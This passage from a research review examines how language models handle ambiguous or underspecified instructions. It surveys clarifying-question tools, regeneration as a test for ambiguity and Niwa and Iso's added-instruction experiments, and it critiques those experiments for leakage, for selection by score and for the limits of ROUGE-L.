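Collapse is a problem for tools that ask the user a question only when programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini. The tool generated up to ten programs from a description. If the programs formed more than one cluster, it wrote a clarifying question about the difference. A second language model, which knew the intended program, answered in place of the user. The tool then added the answer to the description and started again. Once all the programs agreed, it returned one of them.

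On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four, which was still 24.5 points below the model's score on the original descriptions. The share also rose to 51.3% on incomplete tasks, from 32.7%, but on contradictory tasks it rose only from 11.2% to 13.8%.

The tool fell short partly because it asked no questions on some tasks. In 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, the first ten programs agreed on a wrong behaviour, so the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything. By the end of the simulation, it had returned a wrong program on which all the samples agreed for 48.7% of the tasks. More than half of these failures came after at least one question and answer.

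The questions can't uncover a reading that is missing from every program the model has written, because they only concern differences between those programs. Suppose the user of the function in task 294 wants the largest whole number, but every program returns the largest number of any kind. If the programs differ only in that some return nothing for an empty list and others report an error, the tool will ask about empty lists. The user's answer makes the programs agree, so the tool never asks about decimals.

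### Different prompts, different defaults

Yang and colleagues found that behaviour on unstated requirements varies, while Richter and Papadakis found that it is often uniform. The results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Yang and colleagues compared prompts and model versions. They generated about 6,000 outputs per model from 60 prompts and 100 test inputs per task, one for each combination, so their experiment couldn't show whether the same prompt and input would give the same result twice.

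In the formula from the previous section, the weights p(z | x, I) depend on the whole instruction I. A model might put a weight of 0.98 on an overview for "Summarize this meeting" and 0.98 on the decisions for "Summarize this meeting for the file". With either wording, the secretary would usually get ten outputs that follow the same reading, but the first set would give overviews and the second would give decisions. A new version of the model could change which reading gets the most weight.

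Riasat (2026) observed this pattern directly in *When Stability Fails*. Three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, received a table of gene measurements and had to choose the top 20 genes. Each model's lists were nearly identical over ten runs of the same prompt. Riasat then compared two prompts, one with more emphasis on statistical significance and the other with more on effect size. Gemini's lists for the two prompts shared only about 3 of 20 genes, GPT-5.2's shared about 17, and Claude's were the same. The study used a single dataset, and the change in emphasis may have altered the request as well as its wording. Still, a user who saw only Gemini's ten matching lists could not have known that a slightly different prompt would replace most of the genes.

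### Checking by regenerating

A user who presses "regenerate" and gets the same result again learns that the model has a strong default for that prompt. This is weak evidence that the default matches what the user meant. It is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model has no other reading available. If the other readings have a combined probability of ε, the chance that k outputs all miss them is

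(1 − ε)^k.

The chance that three outputs all miss the other readings falls below 5% only if ε, the combined probability of those readings, is above 63%. Even if the model adopts other readings half of the time, three outputs will all miss them one time in eight. By the same 5% standard, ten matching outputs rule out only values of ε above 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 outputs, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

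Disagreement between a model's answers can also mislead. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 factual questions in three forms. One form had a single answer, another had several acceptable answers, and the third was missing a detail needed to answer it. A request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War is clear, but a model can give different answers and be right each time. When a detail was missing, the five models tested, none of them a reasoning model, nearly always picked a reading and answered with apparent confidence. Measures based on agreement between answers therefore tended to flag clear questions with several answers and overlook the ambiguous ones.

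Two readings can also lead to the same answer. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) give the example of the world's tallest building, which may be the same whether height means the highest occupied floor or the tip of the spire. They had a model list possible interpretations of a request and measured how varied the list was, without generating any answers. This method scored 63.3 at detecting ambiguity, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while the best method that compared answers scored 60.9. It also used much less computation, but neither score is high enough to rely on.

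Rewording a request or trying it on another model is a more informative test for ambiguity than repeating the same prompt. The features of the output that change are likely to be ones the instruction left open. The test can still miss a reading that doesn't appear in any of the outputs, and some changes will reflect real differences in meaning between the wordings.

The text around an output sometimes reveals the choice too. In Zhang and Coston's child-welfare setting, 57% of the newer models' replies to the prompt without a hint acknowledged the effect of past decisions but included code that did not account for it. Most of those replies warned that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention. But in *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of data-science agents on ambiguous tasks, each model flagged its choice in the final answer as something the user could override in at most 4% of runs.

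### From code to prose

The variation between prompts also occurs in prose, since Yang and colleagues measured it in travel advice and product descriptions. It is less clear how often repeated runs of the same request for a summary or a story produce the same wrong reading. Researchers can compare two programs by running them on the same inputs, but they have to judge for themselves whether two summaries differ in substance or only in wording.

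Automatic measures can overstate how similar outputs are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported that more than 70 models gave repetitive answers to open-ended requests, and that different models often gave similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that some of this similarity arises because the texts answer the same prompt. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues used.

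Schaeffer and colleagues also found outputs clustering on one answer. Of the 750 metaphors about time they collected from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, so the models could produce alternatives without any change to the prompt. But a request for a metaphor isn't ambiguous if the user would accept any good one, so the result concerns the variety of ideas more than the choice between readings.

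How much outputs vary also depends on what one measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and repeated runs of the same prompt for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. Regenerating might therefore give a user a longer list, but changing the prompt would be a better way to get more original ideas.

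A summary also involves several choices. Niwa and Iso found almost five open points per example in their collection. Suppose a model takes its default on each of five points 90% of the time, independently. Two summaries then match on any one point with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all five with probability 0.82^5, or about 37%. Most pairs will therefore differ on at least one point, even though every default is strong. Regenerated summaries can look varied while the one point the user cares about, such as the theme, stays the same.

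## How much do added instructions help in a controlled test?

If a model's summaries keep focusing on the wrong theme, a user can add a sentence naming the right one. To measure how much such sentences help, Niwa and Iso added them to the instructions for a large set of writing tasks and checked whether four models (LLaMA-2 7B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5) then wrote something closer to the reference text. Their study, first published in February 2024, was the original test of the approach, but its models are now several generations old.

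### Writing the added sentences

The dataset has 2,500 examples, all from the text-generation tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. Niwa and Iso left out tasks whose outputs were one or two words long or contained only numbers or symbols. They set aside 500 examples as demonstrations for models in other tests and used the remaining 2,000 for evaluation.

Each example needed a candidate sentence for each of the six kinds of missing information. Niwa and Iso thought the tasks were too open-ended for crowdworkers, so they automated most of the writing.

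For keywords and length, a program follows fixed rules and uses only the reference text. A keyword extractor called YAKE ranks the key phrases in that text, and the added sentence asks the model to include the top n of them, where

n = max { m : m ≤ 4 and w₁ + … + w_m ≤ 0.4 W }.

Here W is the number of words in the reference text and w_i is the number in the i-th phrase. The sentence therefore lists at most four phrases, which together make up at most 40% of the reference text's words. The reference summary of the rail strike has 22 words, so its key phrases could total up to eight words.

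The length rule rounds the reference text's word count down and up to the nearest ten to get a range, because models can't reliably hit an exact word count. For the strike summary, the instruction is "Answer with 20 to 30 words". If the reference text has ten words or fewer, the instruction sets only an upper limit.

A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 wrote the other four kinds. Niwa and Iso first filled in the templates by hand for 100 examples, taking care not to give away the answer or repeat the instruction. They trained GPT-3.5 on these, then gave it the instruction, the input, the reference text and a template for each new example. The prompts differed by kind:

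- For context, the model wrote a paragraph of background in which it should not be obvious which part matched the output.
- For planning, it listed one short topic for each sentence of the reference text.
- For style, it chose from 24 labels, including "journalistic", "humorous" and "passive-aggressive", or answered "neutral".
- For theme, it briefly described the main content of the reference text.

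All six kinds of sentence therefore come from the text that the test later uses as its target, which creates a risk of leakage.

### Two filters

Each candidate sentence had to pass two filters. In the first, GPT-4 judged whether the sentence made the instruction less ambiguous, more ambiguous or neither, and only sentences judged to reduce ambiguity passed. GPT-4's judgments matched human judgments 91% of the time.

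The second filter checked whether the sentence was useful. GPT-4 wrote 20 outputs with the original instruction and 20 with the sentence added. The sentence passed only if it raised the ROUGE-L score against the reference text by a statistically significant amount. All the sentences in the finished dataset had therefore already helped GPT-4, and the main experiment tested whether they also helped other models.

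Only the theme sentence passed for the strike article. The length sentence may have failed because the original instruction already asked for a single sentence.

The table shows how many of the 2,000 evaluation examples kept a sentence of each kind.

| Kind | Share of examples | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 38.6% | 772 |
| Context | 34.6% | 692 |
| Theme | 27.7% | 554 |
| Length | 18.5% | 370 |
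| Planning | 5.9% | 118 |
| Style | 1.6% | 32 |

About 72% of the evaluation examples have at least one added sentence, and 36% have two or more. Niwa and Iso round the first figure to 75% for the dataset as a whole. The average is 1.27 added sentences per example, although they had found nearly five ambiguous points per example by hand. The number is lower partly because the dataset allows only one sentence of each kind and the filters removed many candidates.

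These percentages therefore don't reliably indicate how often instructions leave something out. Few of the original instructions are likely to have specified a style, yet a style sentence was kept in only 1.6% of examples, because a label such as "formal" rarely brought GPT-4's wording measurably closer to the reference text. A user writing a letter of condolence might still care more about style than about keywords.

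### The main results

Niwa and Iso compared three versions of each instruction: the original, one that included all the surviving sentences for that example, and one that included a single generic sentence. They produced the generic sentences with the same pipeline, using the template "Additional information: ___". For a summarization task, the generic sentence might be a request to include the main points of the passage, with slight adjustments for conciseness.

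Each model wrote 20 outputs per example at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves its word probabilities unadjusted. Niwa and Iso did not test GPT-4 because they had used it to help build the dataset. The table shows the gains over the original instruction.

| Model | ROUGE-L, generic sentence | ROUGE-L, specific sentences | BERTScore, generic sentence | BERTScore, specific sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
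| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.44 | 7.96 | 1.13 | 9.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 6.83 | 0.59 | 7.78 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.46 | 8.56 | 1.14 | 9.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.47 | 15.02 | 1.69 | 13.62 |

In their table, Niwa and Iso label these numbers "relative gains", which could mean percentages of the starting score. But in their abstract, they describe the 15.02 as an increase in points. From a starting score of 0.165, a 15.02% increase would give 0.190, while a 15.02-point increase would give 0.315.

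The main results are almost certainly in points rather than percentages. In a smaller trial, where people chose from sentences suggested by a model, Niwa and Iso describe a rise in ROUGE-L from 0.165 to 0.217 as 5.2 points, so one point is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. That rise is 32% in relative terms. If the main results were percentages, sentences chosen from a model's suggestions would have helped about twice as much as sentences written with the reference text in view, which is hard to believe.

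When the output and the reference text both have 22 words, a gain of 15 points in ROUGE-L means about three more matching words. The gain for LLaMA-2 means fewer than two. ROUGE-L is here the length of the longest common subsequence divided by 22, so a starting score of 0.165 corresponds to between three and four matching words. These improvements are substantial relative to that low score, but even the best result would leave most of the words in a one-sentence summary unmatched. Many of the differences may be harmless, since a good summary can use other words.

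GPT-3.5 gained far more than the other three models. It may have been better at using the added sentences, or it may have benefited because a version of the same model wrote most kinds of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Mistral gained less than LLaMA-2, which has about the same number of parameters, and the much larger Mixtral gained only slightly more than either.

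### What the generic sentence controls for

The generic sentence was included to test whether adding any text at all would help. It barely helped, raising ROUGE-L by less than half a point for three of the models. Bayes' rule predicts roughly this result, because a request to include the main points, like a request to "be accurate", fits nearly every reading, while a sentence naming replacement buses as the theme fits only one.

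Niwa and Iso conclude from the results that their six categories are important, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories. The category-based additions were more specific than the generic sentence, and many examples had several of them, with a combined length that averaged 49 words per example and reached 276. A fairer test would compare them with free-form additions that were equally long and specific. The results are good evidence that specific information helps, but much weaker evidence that users should organize it under these six headings.

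### Which kinds helped most

Every kind of added instruction raised ROUGE-L for nearly all the models. Niwa and Iso found that context, keywords and theme brought substantial improvements, which they attribute to the direct link between these kinds of instruction and the content of the output.

The scoring method probably contributes to this pattern. ROUGE-L counts shared words, so an instruction can raise the score directly by supplying some of those words or pointing to the part of the article they come from, and keywords do so most directly.

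Extra words in the output also lower the score, because F1 divides twice the number of matching words by the combined length of the two texts. Suppose the reference text is the 22-word strike summary and a model writes 60 words, ten of which match it in order. The score is 20/82, or 0.24. If a length instruction cuts the output to 25 words and eight still match, the score rises to 16/47, or 0.34, even though fewer words match.

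A style label such as "Write in a formal style" doesn't specify which facts to include, and a writer can express the same fact formally in many ways. The results for style are also the least certain because they rest on only about 32 examples.

### Did the outputs become more alike?

Niwa and Iso expected a good added instruction to shrink the set of valid outputs as well as move the model towards the desired ones. To test this, they compared the outputs with each other. For N outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_N from the same instruction and input, their measure is the average ROUGE-L over all pairs:

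Intra-RL = (2 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ_{j<k} ROUGE-L(ŷ_j, ŷ_k).

With 20 outputs there are 190 pairs. A higher score means that the outputs share more of their wording.

The category-based sentences raised the score by 0.16 for LLaMA-2, 0.25 for Mistral, 0.30 for Mixtral and 0.66 for GPT-3.5. The generic sentence lowered it by 0.08 or 0.09 for the first three models and raised it by 0.16 for GPT-3.5. The scores moved in the direction Niwa and Iso expected, but the size of the changes is hard to interpret. If these numbers are points, like the others in the same table, the largest gain is only 0.0066 on the scale from 0 to 1, too small for a reader to notice. If "relative gain" means a fraction of the starting score, the similarity of GPT-3.5's outputs rose by two thirds. Points are the more natural reading, but the table has no starting scores to confirm it.

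A very small increase would be compatible with the large gains in ROUGE-L against the reference text. Suppose that two summaries of the strike article score 0.5 against each other if they have the same theme and 0.2 if they don't. If a model writes ten summaries about trains and ten about buses, 90 of the pairs share a theme and 100 do not, so the average is

(90 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.2) / 190 = 0.34.

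When the user adds a sentence naming buses as the theme, all 20 summaries are about buses and the average rises to 0.5. But if the model had a strong default and had already written all 20 summaries about trains, the average stays at 0.5 after the addition, even though every summary has changed from the wrong theme to the right one.

The second case resembles the semantic collapse that Richter and Papadakis found in code. An added instruction can replace one strong default with another, so similar outputs are weak evidence that it resolved the ambiguity. Comparing the outputs with the reference text is more informative.

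### Following the longer instructions

Each added requirement is one more that a model can fail to meet. To check whether the additions made the instructions too complicated, Niwa and Iso asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each output followed its instruction in 100 random examples.

| Model | Original instruction | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.87 | 4.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.41 | 4.59 |
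| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.46 | 4.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.12 | 4.43 |

The ratings rose for all four models. Niwa and Iso suggest that clearer and more specific criteria are easier to follow. The increases are modest, and the model that filtered the sentences also gave the ratings. Still, the results show no sign that one or two extra sentences overloaded even a small model from 2023.

With the original instructions, three of the four models averaged above 4 on GPT-4's rating scale. A 4 meant an accurate and detailed output with negligible issues, so most of these models' outputs were valid by GPT-4's standard. The same models still had a lot to gain when Niwa and Iso compared their outputs with the reference texts, as one would expect if the problem was what the instructions left out.

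Niwa and Iso estimated that processing the extra words cost an average of $0.0000245 per request for GPT-3.5, using prices from the time and counting each word as one token, the unit in which developers charge for text. For a real user, the larger burden is working out what to add. Niwa and Iso's pipeline could extract that from the reference text, which a user doesn't have.

### Evidence from newer models

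A brief search found no rerun of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a tutorial from Niwa and Iso's laboratory, Megagon Labs, which applies the method to GPT-4o-mini, a model from July 2024. The tutorial uses one instruction, "Summarize this article!", with the Wikipedia article on sushi and no reference text, and is not meant to reproduce the original experiment.

GPT-4o-mini first suggested possible additions to the instruction. The user in the demonstration chose a length of 100 words and a request to explain the significance of sushi in Japanese culture, including its preparation and etiquette. The one refined summary in the tutorial has 93 words and covers all of these points. Much like the summaries from the original instruction, it opens with a definition of sushi and a list of styles, so the additions only partly replaced the default content.

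The tutorial also compares ten outputs from each instruction using average pairwise ROUGE-L. The score fell from 0.433 to 0.381, so the refined outputs were less alike. The tutorial calls this a "diversity score" and mistakenly treats the fall as a sign of greater consistency. With only one article and so few outputs, the result is weak evidence about GPT-4o-mini in general, but it is another case where an addition changed what the model wrote without making its outputs more uniform.

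Experiments with other designs suggest that specific additions still help current models. In Zhang and Coston's child-welfare test, most replies from five recent models contained unsuitable code until the prompt described how interventions affect outcomes, and almost none did afterwards. This gain isn't comparable with the much smaller ones in Niwa and Iso's results because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and Coston checked whether the code addressed the right target, which could depend on a single piece of missing information, while Niwa and Iso scored how closely a whole text matched one person's wording. It remains unknown how much the same additions would raise a 2026 model's ROUGE-L score.

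## How much of that gain could be an artefact of the test?

Niwa and Iso drew the added instructions from the reference text, which the outputs were scored against, and kept only those that had raised GPT-4's score. Both choices could make added instructions look more useful than they would be to someone with no finished text to work from. GPT-3.5's gain of 15 ROUGE-L points is therefore probably larger than the gain in ordinary use.

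### Leakage from the reference text

An added sentence can reveal part of the reference text to the model if it was written with access to that text. Niwa and Iso therefore instructed GPT-3.5 not to give away the answer. Their prompt for themes, for example, allowed hints of the reference text but not its full content. The added sentences shared less wording with the reference texts (a ROUGE score of 0.177) than the inputs did (0.229), and Niwa and Iso concluded that the constraint had worked.

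The inputs are an easy standard to beat, because an input is often much longer than its reference text, and a difference in length lowers F1. The strike article has about 160 words and its reference summary has 22. Even if the article contained the summary word for word, F1 would be only

2 × 22 / (160 + 22) = 0.24.

A sentence can also reveal what the reference summary covers without sharing any of its words. "Discuss how road operators will help stranded passengers" has no words in common with the reference summary of the strike article, but it would steer a model to the right part of the article. The theme sentence in the dataset, "Provision of alternative transport during a train drivers' strike", also shares wording with the summary. Five of its nine words appear there in the same order, which gives an F1 of 0.32. They include the phrase "train drivers' strike", which is in the summary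 but not in the article. GPT-3.5 may have worked out the phrase from the name of the drivers' union, Aslef, but it also had the summary to copy from.

Keywords, by design, give the model some of the words in the reference summary. If a model wrote 22 words and included all eight keywords that the rule allows for the strike summary, in the right order, those eight alone would give it a score of 8/22, or 0.36.

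A real user would have some of this information. Someone compiling a bulletin for stranded commuters knows they want to read about alternative transport, and could ask for it before seeing the article. They would be less likely to know that the summary they want has between 20 and 30 words or contains the phrase "rail replacement services". The theme sentence is therefore a more realistic clarification than a list of keywords from a text the user has never seen.

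Niwa and Iso's generic sentences partly answer the charge of leakage. The same pipeline produced them, yet they barely helped, so access to the reference text isn't enough to produce a large gain. But a request to include the main points of a passage contains nothing specific to the reference text, so the comparison shows that vague sentences leak little without establishing how much the specific ones leak.

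The comparison may also have been unfair. Niwa and Iso state that the generic sentences came from the "same generation pipeline", but they don't say whether those sentences had to pass the same two filters. If they didn't, the experiment compared sentences that had already helped GPT-4 with untested ones. This could matter a lot, because the generic template, "Additional information: ___", is almost identical to the context template, "Additional context: ___", and the context sentences helped substantially.

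### Selection by score

About 79% of the candidate sentences failed one of the two filters. Some of the rest may have passed the ROUGE-L filter by luck. That should not have inflated the main results much, because Niwa and Iso ran the main experiment with different models and new outputs.

The larger problem is that the filter removed sentences that made no difference. Suppose one candidate sentence in five raises the score by 10 points and the other four do nothing. An experiment that uses only the sentence that passed the filter will find a gain of 10 points, while a user who adds one of the five at random can expect a gain of 2. Real users don't choose at random, and may have a good idea of what their instruction left out. But the published gain is still an average over sentences known to raise the score, and a user can't check whether a sentence does so without a reference text.

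The filter also removed sentences whose effects ROUGE-L can't detect, which may be why so few style sentences survived.

### One reference text for many acceptable outputs

Consider two summaries of the strike article:

- "Coach operators nationwide are ready to carry passengers while trains are cancelled."
- "Dozens of bus companies have offered vehicles during the rail strike."

Either summary would do for the commuters' bulletin. The one about coach operators shares only one word with the reference summary and has a ROUGE-L score of 0.06. The one about bus companies shares ten words with the reference, in the same order, and scores 0.61. If a list of keywords led a model to write the second summary instead of the first, the score would rise by 0.55 with no benefit to the user.

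An added instruction can move an output into D, the set of desired outputs defined in the first section, or move it within D, closer to the reference text. Only the first change helps the user, but both raise the score. BERTScore reduces this problem by giving credit for related words, and its gains were about as large as those in ROUGE-L, which suggests that the models did more than copy words from the added sentences. But BERTScore also compares each output with only one text, so an acceptable summary on a slightly different point still scores lower.

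### When people choose from a model's suggestions

Niwa and Iso also ran a trial closer to real use. For 100 examples, GPT-3.5 suggested sentences to add without seeing the reference text. It wrote 2,140 suggestions, or about two sets of ten per example, with each set covering one kind of missing information. Human annotators who knew the reference text then chose the suggestion from each set that seemed most likely to bring a model's output closer to that text.

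With the chosen sentences added, ROUGE-L rose from 0.165 to 0.217 and BERTScore from 0.273 to 0.319. In a 22-word summary, the rise in ROUGE-L amounts to about one more matching word. Niwa and Iso also checked the outputs by hand and found that, where the quality had changed, the new output was closer to the reference text in 94% of cases.

This trial removes most of the leakage. GPT-3.5 did not see the target text, so information about it could reach the model only through the annotators' choices. A choice among ten options conveys at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Two such choices convey less than seven bits, far less than a sentence written while looking at the target could convey. The annotators also chose the sentences by judgement, without first testing whether they raised the score.

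However, the annotators still had a finished text to work towards, which a user doesn't have. The trial also had no version with randomly chosen suggestions, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from choosing a good suggestion rather than from adding any specific sentence. The scores again depended on a single reference text.

The gain of 5.2 points is about a third of GPT-3.5's gain in the main experiment. Leakage and selection may account for much of the ten-point difference, but the examples and the sentences also differed, so we can't attribute all of it to leakage and selection. A user who writes an instruction from scratch might do better than an annotator limited to ten suggestions.

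### Judging answers with more context

Human judges don't need a reference text, but they face the same ambiguity as the model. A judge who doesn't know who asked "Is coffee good for you?" can't tell whether an answer about antioxidants suits that person. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of giving judges the missing context.

They took 3,580 queries from five test sets and had three language models decide which ones needed context. All three agreed on 1,881. The models then wrote follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?", and GPT-4o picked one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent user. Queries had about nine follow-up questions on average. In a check on 154 queries, people considered about 76% of the questions important.

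Judges compared answers from pairs of models under three conditions: nobody received the context, only the judges received it, or both the judges and the models received it. For each pair and condition, three people judged each of 100 examples, and five language models judged the full set.

Without context, on average 66% to 71% of the human judgements on an example matched the majority view, depending on the pair of models. This is low, since three people picking at random between the two answers and a tie would average 63%. Agreement rose by 3 to 5 points when only the judges received the context, and by 3 to 9 points when the models received it too. Only the largest of these increases was statistically significant. Agreement among the language-model judges rose by 3 to 11 points, and every increase was significant.

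Part of the increase may come from the procedure. When context was provided, Malaviya and colleagues had people check each answer against every follow-up question before giving an overall preference, and told the language-model judges to do the same. Any shared checklist might make judges agree more. The judges' reasons did improve, however, as the share concerning surface features such as style and length fell by 5 to 7 points.

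The table shows the percentage of wins for each model in a pair. The rest were ties.

| Pair | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| | Language models | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| | Language models | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
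| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |
| | Language models | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |

Giving context only to the judges changed the winner in all three pairs when language models judged, although Claude's original lead was tiny, and in none when humans judged. Two of the human rankings did change when the models writing the answers also received the context, but their answers had changed too. The human samples were also small. Gemini's original lead over GPT-4o works out to 40 wins to 33, which could easily be due to chance.

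Malaviya and colleagues used the same approach to find out which users default answers suit. GPT-4o answered queries without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant each answer was to various kinds of user. Ratings were higher for people with a basic knowledge of the topic than for experts, and were also higher for Western cultural contexts, middle and high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings of 75 queries agreed moderately with Gemini's on age and culture, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.53, but only weakly on income, at 0.28, so the apparent bias towards richer users is uncertain.

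The experiment has a basic limitation for judging Niwa and Iso's gains, because it compared one model with another and never compared the same model's answers with and without the context. The users were also imaginary, so nobody could say whether an answer was what they had meant.

### When users judge the results

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, made the more direct comparison. People requested a document, answered the model's questions about it, and saw two versions, one written with their answers and one without. In their comments, users described the version with the answers as better but too long, and some complained that it ignored instructions such as length limits. Some valued the questions themselves, which could have made them more generous towards the result.

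In *CollabLLM* (2025), 201 people each wrote a document with an ordinary model, a model prompted to be proactive, or a model trained to collaborate over a whole conversation. Of the people who used the trained model, 57% rated their document "very good", compared with 39% for the ordinary model. People using the trained model also spent 10% less time than those using the ordinary model and 16% less than those using the prompted one. The training affected more than the model's questions, so these differences can't be attributed to clarification alone.

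People also seem to like being asked for context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied 163 people who brought their own health questions to language models. Participants valued requests for context even when these delayed the answer by several turns.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in an experiment with 180 people that such approval can be misleading. Participants received recommendations for everyday decisions, and half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Some of the recommendations contained a deliberate error. In one case, a smart lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally and followed that preference, but recommended an arrangement that would take two weeks.

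People who had answered questions rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 in the other group, and accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46%. Some of this difference was reasonable, because their recommendations matched their stated preferences, while the other group's matched randomly chosen ones. But they also accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 39% in the other group, and spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation instead of 81. They were more likely to accept an error on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than one on another topic (43%). Measuring only users' satisfaction after clarification could therefore overstate how much the questions improved the output.

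*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) measured the output itself. Each of 76 people looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered an assistant's questions for as long as they wished. The assistant never saw the photograph. The researchers then compared the photograph with images generated from the original request and from the final description. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the final images were closer to the photograph by an average of 0.0085 with an untrained assistant and 0.0160 with one trained to ask useful questions.

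The trained assistant had no significant advantage when people answered no questions or only one, which is expected if its advantage came from the answers. This design prevents the kind of leakage found in Niwa and Iso's pipeline, but it still scores similarity to a single target. The participants could also look at that target throughout, whereas someone who asks for a summary usually has no such target.

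### A test that would isolate clarification

A better test would start with several people who give the same instruction for the same text but want different things. For a transcript of the governors' meeting, the secretary might want the decisions while a teacher wants a notice for parents. Each person would write down what they need from the summary before seeing any questions or outputs, then answer the model's questions without a reference text.

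The same model would write several summaries from each of four versions of the instruction:

- the original instruction
- the instruction with a generic sentence of about the same length as the person's answers
- the instruction with another person's answers
- the instruction with the person's own answers

Everyone would see all the versions in random order, without labels, and mark each summary as acceptable or not. Because everyone would have answered questions first, being asked couldn't favour one version. People might still recognise their own answers in a summary, so independent judges should also check the summaries against the needs each person wrote down at the start. To avoid selection bias, the analysis would include every set of answers, whether or not it improved the result.

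If A is the share of summaries that people accept, the total effect of clarification splits into two parts:

A(own) − A(original) = [A(own) − A(other)] + [A(other) − A(original)].

The first bracket is the value of having this person's answers rather than someone else's. The second is the effect of adding specific detail unrelated to this person's wishes. Another person's answers could also point the model to the wrong reading, which would make the first bracket larger. The generic sentence is a more neutral comparison.

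This test assumes that people know what they want before they see a summary. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, argue that people often don't when it comes to qualities such as originality, because they may discover what they mean by the word only when they see it applied to examples. Similarly, the secretary might not realise that deadlines matter until the model asks about them. Participants should therefore revise their list of needs after the questions, and the judges should score the summaries against both the original and revised lists. If the scores improve only against the revised list, the questions have changed what people want as well as giving the model information about it.

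## Do added instructions help equally across tasks?

An added instruction can only settle what the original instruction and the input leave open. In the formula p(z | x, I), the weight on each reading depends on the input x as well as the instruction I, and some inputs leave a model little to guess. When a model is asked to correct the grammar of a sentence, the sentence determines nearly every word of the output, whereas a model asked to write a question about a passage may have dozens of good ones to choose from.

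The input therefore limits how much clarification can help. Suppose the model carries out every reading perfectly, and a share d of the users who type an instruction want its default reading. Clarification can then raise the share of users who get what they meant by at most 1 − d. In the example of the governors' meeting, the overview suited 60% of users, so clarification could add at most 40 points. For grammar correction, d is probably close to 1, so clarification could add very little.

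### Tasks whose input settles most of the output

Niwa and Iso break down their added sentences across 29 kinds of task. Their table's caption describes the figures as experimental results, but they appear to be the share of examples that received each kind of sentence. A dash marks a kind that no example received, and the figures for small tasks are simple fractions, such as 2/13 for grammar correction. The table below shows percentages for seven of the tasks. The last column sums each row to give the average number of added sentences per example.

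| Task | Context | Keywords | Length | Planning | Style | Theme | Sentences per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story composition | 36 | 71 | 26 | 14 | 4 | 32 | 1.8 |
| Summarization | 34 | 51 | 26 | 22 | 1 | 35 | 1.7 |
| Title generation | 39 | 45 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 59 | 1.6 |
| Question generation | 27 | 36 | 15 | 7 | 0.2 | 48 | 1.3 |
| Long answers to questions | 44 | 26 | 35 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 1.2 |
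| Describing code | 22 | 8 | 11 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Grammar correction | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Because every sentence had to pass the ROUGE-L filter, these figures are only a rough guide to how often users leave something out. The order still makes sense, because a story can develop in almost any direction, while a description of a function has to state what the function does. Niwa and Iso make a similar point about code, where the task is to preserve the input's content.

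Grammar correction is an extreme case. Suppose a 12-word sentence contains one wrong verb form. A model that returns the sentence unchanged scores 0.92 against the reference text, and one that fixes the verb scores 1. An added instruction can therefore raise the score by almost nothing, so few could pass the filter. The figures for this task also appear to come from only 13 examples.

Yang and colleagues list 20 requirements for code explanations, which suggests that a request to describe code may leave more unspecified than the table indicates. The function determines which facts are true, but not whether the reader is a beginner. ROUGE-L against a single reference description would detect few of these differences.

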